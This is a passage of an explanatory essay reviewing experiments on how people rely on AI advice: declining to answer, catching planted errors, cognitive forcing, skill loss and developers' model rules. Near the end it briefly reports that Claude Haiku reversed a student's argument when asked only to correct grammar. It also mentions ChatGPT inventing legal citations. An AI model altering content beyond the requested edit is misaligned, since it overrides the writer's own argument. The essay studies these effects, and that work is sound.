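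*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have learned from text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

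The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer. In the experiments with payment, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know."

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% |
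| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| 3, payment and constant reminders of it | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% |
| 4, AI shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, unpaid participants were right 27.5 per cent of the time without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions people would have left blank. Unpaid participants' confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the second experiment, the only one to measure it.

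Unpaid participants had little reason to decline a question, since they lost nothing by typing the AI's answer. The paid groups are a better test, because at those rates answering makes sense only for someone with at least an even chance of being right. In the second experiment, paid participants with AI got 17 per cent of questions right, declined 2 per cent and got the other 81 per cent wrong, an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI would have lost about 8 cents.

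Payment made people with access to the AI consult it less and answer more accurately. It didn't reduce the AI's effect on how often people declined, though Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment. They compare their results with an experiment from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced over-reliance by holding people accountable for accuracy.

These experiments don't measure whether AI helps or harms people overall, because the researchers designed the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. With a reliable system, answering more questions instead of saying "I don't know" would usually be an improvement. Even on these questions, newer models such as GPT-5.5 were often right, though all three that the researchers checked failed on the hardest one. Nobody yet knows whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the advice is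 usually correct. But they can stop as readily for bad advice as for good, especially if they have no way to tell which they are getting.

An officer who is asked how quickly shop takings will recover may not know. The fourth experiment suggests that if the system gives a figure of six months, it can keep the officer from saying "I don't know", even when the officer never asked for a forecast.

### Which errors do people catch?

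The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that effort and attitudes affect how people check AI suggestions. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure labelled as the AI's, and asked them to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make.

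| Error in the suggestion | How often people caught it | A similar error on the parking page |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or invented digit | 82% | 46 spaces instead of 64 |
| A real figure from the wrong row or column | About 77% | Last year's takings given as this year's |
| A figure that breaks one of the rules for the task | 31% | Income from the whole town counted as the square's |

Participants had the rules on every screen, so missing information doesn't explain the low figure for the last kind of error. To catch those errors, they had to understand and apply a rule, whereas they could find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers. On one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies report emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it. Lack of knowledge made people reject a correct figure as well as accept wrong ones.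 Since nobody did the task without suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the AI label caused.

Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones than the other half did, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The officer may likewise reject more sentences by clicking a "reject" button than if each rejection also required writing a replacement.

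Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, unlike the payments in the film experiments. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The last explanation fits the results well, since a bonus wouldn't help participants who didn't understand the rule.

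Many of the participants in these experiments were online workers with no stake in the subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on work suited to their field, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies that tested experts this way. That is a good reason not to apply a figure from a film quiz to work in a council office. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

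### Good advice that people reject

People also ignore AI when it is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources, so those who could use it missed most of its potential benefit.

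*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that later trials have had better results. One found that GPT-4 modestly improved performance on patient care tasks, and others suggest larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or work with it more collaboratively. The 2024 result therefore reflects how those physicians used a particular model more than any fixed limit on what doctors can gain.

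People can become averse to AI when it disagrees with them. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026), a study of 432 employees, found that stronger conflict between an AI's recommendation and a person's own judgement increased cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that clash, and examines how this discomfort contributes to aversion to AI. In three experiments described in IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, people tended to dismiss contradictory suggestions when events were going as they expected, and often assumed that the AI was malfunctioning. But after a surprise, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own.

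These results can be consistent with Shaw and Nave's. People who ask an AI for help because they are stuck may have no answer for it to contradict, but a physician with a diagnosis in mind does. The pathologists, who had already made their own estimates, switched to the system's side in only 67 of 560 cases. An officer who strongly expects shop takings to stay down may dismiss a sound forecast, then accept a false statement about consultation because they had never thought about the subject.

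*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds, posing as a person to some of them. People argued less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine, so they don't rehearse the reasons for their own view. The AI's advantage shrank when people believed it could be persuaded, and disappeared when they received a single message they could not reply to. The effect may therefore be stronger for an officer who discusses the forecast in a chat than for one who reads it in a finished draft. But the experiments tested whether people changed their opinions, not whether they accepted errors.

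Seeing an AI tool make mistakes reduces people's reliance on it, though perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The last column shows what that chance would be worth if the tool succeeded as often for them as in the demonstration.

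| Failures seen | Average bid | Value of one chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid only 6 cents less for the bad tool than for the good one, though it was worth 20 cents less. They therefore undervalued the good tool by much more, although some may have doubted their own ability to write instructions for it, or disliked the risk. Bids were similar whether the tool had failed on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more.

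In the emissions experiment, by contrast, starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. The difference may be that Anthis and colleagues told people how often the tool had failed, whereas the people checking emissions had to notice the errors themselves. People can't lose trust in a system over mistakes they don't notice, and someone who approves a false figure and hears no complaint may even count it as a success for the system.

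### Short answers and whole pages

In the experiments on puzzles, films, emissions, scans and tissue, participants all gave a short answer, a rating or a number. The results show how people treat a single claim when asked to judge it. An officer reading a finished page also has to find the claims that need judging.

If the officer catches each type of error as often as the people checking emissions did, they will catch both a wrong digit and a figure that breaks a rule on the same page only 25 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.31). This assumes that catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching the other. The officer may do better because they know the town, or worse because nobody has put a question beside each figure.

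Court filings provide direct evidence that people sometimes approve AI text that is wrong. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other signed the brief without checking the cases. Courts have since found invented citations in many other filings. These cases show that approval can fail even when a check takes minutes and the person who signs can be punished for skipping it. But the number of cases isn't enough to establish how often approval fails, which also depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and how many invented citations they remove before anyone else sees them. The number could rise because more lawyers use AI, even if each of them checks more carefully.

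Some contrary evidence comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial that tested whether access to a chatbot's assessments changed what physicians wrote in their medical notes. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. There were also no significant differences in how the two groups' notes covered patients' histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have caught a mistake, because the trial did not plant errors for them to find.

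The experiments on slanted suggestions and on editing AI-written abstracts did not measure what share of false statements writers accept.

The chatbot experiments tested whether people would reject a wrong answer, so they also don't show how often people overlook something a page leaves out, such as a one-year trial.

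## What keeps a person's own judgement in the work?

Researchers have tested several ways to keep people's own judgement in work they do with AI. The simplest is to have them think before they consult the AI. Others are to make them give reasons for accepting a suggestion and to teach them how the system works. All of these methods depend on people being able to recognise a mistake, and there is some evidence that relying on AI weakens that ability.

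### Thinking first, with and without time for it

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people in the United States to play city councillors. A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. They had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay explaining their decision.

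Three groups could ask a GPT-4o chatbot questions about the documents, either for the first third of the time, for the last third or throughout. A fourth group never had it. About half of each group had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost a point for each invention, writing error or repetition.

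| AI available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes, but people who started alone wrote the best ones when they had 30. The reversal as a whole is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), though with 30 minutes no single group's essays were significantly better than another's. The firmer result is that the 20 extra minutes added 3 to 4 points for people who started alone and only about 1 point for people who started with AI.

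The first and third rows of the table make the fairest comparison. Given 30 minutes, both groups had the chatbot for 10 and worked without it for 20, so only the order differed. Those who had it first seem to have done less with their time alone. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned to the writer. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started alone found about two more of these arguments, while people who started with AI found almost no additional ones.

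Few participants asked the chatbot to do the work for them. Those who had it from the start mostly used it to summarise documents or clarify points, and direct copying was rare. Zhi and colleagues suggest that even a summary can settle a person's idea of which documents matter. People who had the chatbot throughout looked at 2.4 documents on average while writing, compared with 3.6 for those who never had it.

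Having AI at the end didn't raise the essay score, but it made the essays more balanced. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer. Among people given 30 minutes, the gap was 3.4 for those who had the chatbot last and 4.4 for those who never had it. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour, which the chatbot had also given them. An officer could do the same by writing the parking page alone and then asking AI for the best case against it.

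People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so someone who thinks less after starting with AI may not realise it.

### More ideas to choose from

In another experiment, teams that started with AI did better work. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) put 444 students at a Chinese university into 148 teams of three. Each team had 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday things, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. They spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 choosing and developing the best, and 10 on a final check. Four raters, who didn't know which teams had used AI, scored the proposals for creativity, mostly on seven-point scales.

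| AI available | Creativity | Ideas written down before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| While collecting ideas | 4.88 | 19.8 |
| While choosing | 4.52 | 3.8 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 |
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 |

The advantage of early access over late access is probably real (p = 0.018), but late access was not clearly better than none.

Huang and colleagues think early access helped because it gave teams more ideas to choose from. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a team keeps its best two. The best two of 4 ideas will average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 will average 1.64 above it. A larger pool therefore helps even if the AI's ideas are no better than the team's own. On similar assumptions, they calculate that the larger pool would add 0.46 points to the creativity score. The actual difference between early access and no AI was 0.49, though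 real teams don't always pick their best ideas.

Their model divides the advantage of early over late access into three parts:

advantage = [M(n + a) − M(n)] + r/(k + r) × [M(n) − μ] + [D₁ − D₂]

M(n) is the average quality of the best k ideas out of n, and a is the number of ideas the AI adds early, so the first part is the benefit of choosing from a larger pool. The second part is the loss in quality from adding r late ideas, of average quality μ, without comparing them with the ones already chosen. Development improves each proposal by D₁ with early access and by D₂ with late access, and the third part is the difference between the two. They differ because a team with more proposals has less time for each.

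Teams with late access behaved much as the model predicts. At the stage when they were supposed to choose among their ideas, 29 per cent of their requests were for new ones, compared with 11 per cent for teams that had AI throughout. They submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI. They were also more likely to put the AI's output into the submission without showing it to their teammates first. Only 5 per cent of their final text came from before the choosing stage, so they had largely abandoned their own ideas. Even so, the raters did not score them below the teams without AI.

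In the experiment, the assistant had hidden instructions to produce many ideas in the first stage and to refine and evaluate them in the second, so the early and late teams differed in both when they got help and what kind they got.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments conflict less than their scores suggest. Teams with early access wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI, and nearly all their other ideas came from the assistant. In both experiments, then, people who started with AI contributed less of their own thinking. The product raters judged each proposal regardless of who had thought of it, so this loss didn't lower the teams' scores. The essay score also counted the chatbot's arguments, but when people had 30 minutes, these didn't make up for the arguments they no longer found themselves.

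Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. There are many ways to combine a backpack with a pet accessory, and a team can often recognise a good one on sight. The council essay drew on a limited set of arguments in seven documents, and judging them required reading the documents. The product teams may also have been short of time, like the essay writers who had 10 minutes, who did well when they had AI from the start.

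Teamwork might also have helped. Three people can argue about the AI's ideas and throw most of them out, and the teams with early access used only about a third of their pool. But Huang and colleagues tested nobody working alone, so their experiment can't show how much teamwork mattered. Giving both tasks to individuals and to teams would measure its effect.

Huang and colleagues explain the conflicting results about timing differently. They argue that whether people see AI's ideas before or after they choose which idea to use matters more than whether AI comes early or late. They cite an experiment in which writers who consulted a model before having ideas of their own converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. Both groups used the model before choosing among their ideas, so the timing of that choice can't explain the difference. The order in which a person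 and an AI contribute can therefore affect both which ideas the person starts with and how many they compare.

Together, the two experiments suggest a sequence for the parking page. The officer would first write down the options they can think of and which one they favour. Then they would ask the system for others, while the choice is still open, and choose without its help. Neither experiment tested this sequence. The 10-minute results suggest that the officer would do better to ask the system first when forty pages are due by Friday.

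### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations.

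Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In one, people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's. In another they had to click to see it, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation straight away, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave such features out. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, though people who don't may need them more.

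*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a forcing design on writing. Students in an American data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One of the flawed revisions cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed the wrong structure for a proposal. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

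The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a short reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who gave reasons rejected 59 per cent of flawed suggestions and 14 per cent of sound ones, a ratio of about four to one. For the other students, the ratio was less than two to one. Giving reasons made students more selective, whereas a general distrust of AI would have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too.

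Deciding on each suggestion separately wasn't enough by itself. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, as many writing tools allow, and 32 per cent did, almost the same as the 31 per cent who accepted all eight one by one.

Many of the students' reasons were shallow. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "worth adding". Of those who rejected the invented or misapplied theory, only 14 mentioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it only because it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, and one asked why they would propose evidence against their own side. Those students would presumably reject a genuine counterargument too.

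Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the reasons helped or the extra time did. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The researchers also didn't measure whether the revised proposals were better.

The effort each option takes may matter as well. In the emissions experiment, people rejected fewer wrong figures when rejecting took extra work and accepting did not. Tao and colleagues asked for a reason either way, so accepting a suggestion no longer saved effort. An officer using this method should therefore write a reason for every paragraph they keep as well as every one they cut. "Matches the town's accounts for last year" would be a better reason for keeping a paragraph than "reads well", because the officer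 has to open the accounts to write it.

A warning is easier to add than any of this, but people can follow it without improving the work. Huang and colleagues reminded some of the teams with early access, after every response, that the AI might be wrong and that they should discuss its ideas. The share of these teams' final sentences that closely matched the AI's output fell from 65 to 47 per cent, but their creativity scores did not change significantly.

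### Does it help to know how the system works?

In *From Use to Oversight*, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues tested whether people who understand how a writing assistant works are better at noticing its mistakes. They asked 48 people who knew little about such tools to write a cover letter with a modified version of CoAuthor. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool, and the others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

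Rismani and colleagues expected people who had seen the longer video to catch more of the mistakes, but those people's letters contained more errors. These participants also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, although they found the tool easier to use. The letters were otherwise about equally good. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

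This is weak evidence that such explanations do harm. Only 42 per cent of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained why one group accepted more faulty suggestions, but with 48 people they could easily have missed it. That analysis was also exploratory. In a pilot with eight people, the group that knew how the system worked accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions (11 per cent against 22).

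The result makes it doubtful that a general explanation of language models is enough to improve checking. An officer who knows that a model draws one token at a time still doesn't know whether the square has 64 parking spaces or 90. Tao and colleagues found that students who spotted the invented theory often did so because they already knew something about theories of learning. For the parking page, an hour spent reading the town's accounts would probably be more useful than an hour spent learning how the system works.

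### What happens to the skills that checking needs

People gain knowledge and skill through practice, and they lose that practice when a system does the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured how people worked alone just after using AI. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, and analysed the results of 1,058.

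In the first two experiments, people worked on fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice tests for American college admissions. People could skip any question, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

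The table shows how people did on the final three questions, which nobody had help with.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test with the AI's help. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken without AI, and the gap in solving fell from 17 points to 6. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar that disappeared, in case losing it discouraged people. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance, although it appeared again in the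 reading experiment.

How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use it, and the few who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, well above the group without access. This suggests that more able or more motivated people were less inclined to ask. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but its three easy problems were a weak measure of ability.

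The experiments don't show that AI damages a skill people already have. People without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while those who asked it for answers had not, so the gap between them may be mostly due to missed practice. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they can't say whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over months.

*PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later remembered less of the material in supervised tests. Other changes over those years could have contributed.

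For an officer who approves drafts, the most relevant skill is finding mistakes in work they didn't produce. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment on this skill with at most 35 participants. Developers worked faster with language models, but were then slower at tasks that depended on understanding the code, such as finding bugs. They generally knew they understood it less well. The sample is small, but the result suggests that checking uses up some of the time that delegating saves.

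### Brain scans and student reflections

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI and thinking, and one of the most disputed. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each group of 18 wrote in three sessions. Eighteen people returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools switched to it. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting them. These effects, which the researchers called "cognitive debt", didn't fully disappear when the ChatGPT users wrote unaided.

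Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the study for opening up the subject but dispute much of the analysis. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, enough for some to look significant by chance, and did not clearly explain how they corrected for this. Weaker connections could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The original paper also gives opposite results for the fourth session on one measure in two places.

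The difficulty people had quoting their own essays is easier to interpret, but Stanković and colleagues point out that reciting a sentence isn't the same as understanding an argument. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used no tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help creates a cognitive debt. This result fits a simpler explanation, that people remember sentences better when they wrote them.

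Writing with AI can also demand a lot of thought. The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 38 undergraduates who took an experimental course on AI and writing at Iowa State University. In one exercise, students had to get a chatbot to produce a convincing falsehood with invented sources. In another, they designed an assistant and decided which parts of a task to leave to a person. A journalism student found that ChatGPT wrote opening paragraphs that broke journalism's rules. It was more useful when the student explained the rules and asked for comments on an opening they had already written.

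Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz based their study on the students' own reflections, had no comparison group, and don't claim that the course made anyone a better writer. Their findings don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Liu's participants could get an answer with one word and had no reason to do more, whereas the students had a teacher who required them to evaluate what they got. Using AI can take more thought for someone who wants the page to be right, but it also makes it easier to finish a page with hardly any thought.

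### What developers tell their models to do

Most of these remedies rely on the user's discipline, or on a teacher or employer who insists on them. Liu and colleagues think neither will be enough while an easier option is always available. They want developers to build systems that sometimes hold back help, as a good mentor does. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 made secondary school students worse at maths once they lost access to it, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

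Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses part of this problem. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on the model and asks whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently to someone who does. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which ought to protect a writer's voice and argument when they ask only for a grammar check.

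In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help people find the truth without pursuing an agenda of their own. In October 2025 the company added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That rule addresses dependence on a chatbot for companionship, which is a different problem from an officer forgetting how to read a set of accounts.

Anthropic's test is sensible for the parking page. The officer might happily give up formatting tables for good, but would probably not endorse losing the ability to tell whether a revenue figure is plausible. The test is hard to apply, though, because a model usually has only one request to go on. "Write one page advising the council" doesn't show whether the officer has written a hundred such pages or is supposed to be learning how, and a chatbot that questioned every request would annoy people who know what they want.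 Zhi and colleagues suggest that when a task calls for careful reasoning, a chatbot could ask for the person's first thoughts or how much time they have. ChatGPT already has a study mode that asks guiding questions, but they note that users have to turn it on themselves.

There is little evidence on whether models follow these written rules. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the solutions beforehand, so their results are better evidence of what people do with instant answers than of how the model would normally respond to a learner. Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars in a grammar edit, which suggests that models don't always follow the rules, but this is a single example from a small model.

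Both kinds of rule would be easy to test. Researchers could ask each new model to correct only the grammar in a few hundred essays and have people count the conclusions that changed. They could also tell a model that they want to learn to do a task, then record how often it does the task for them.
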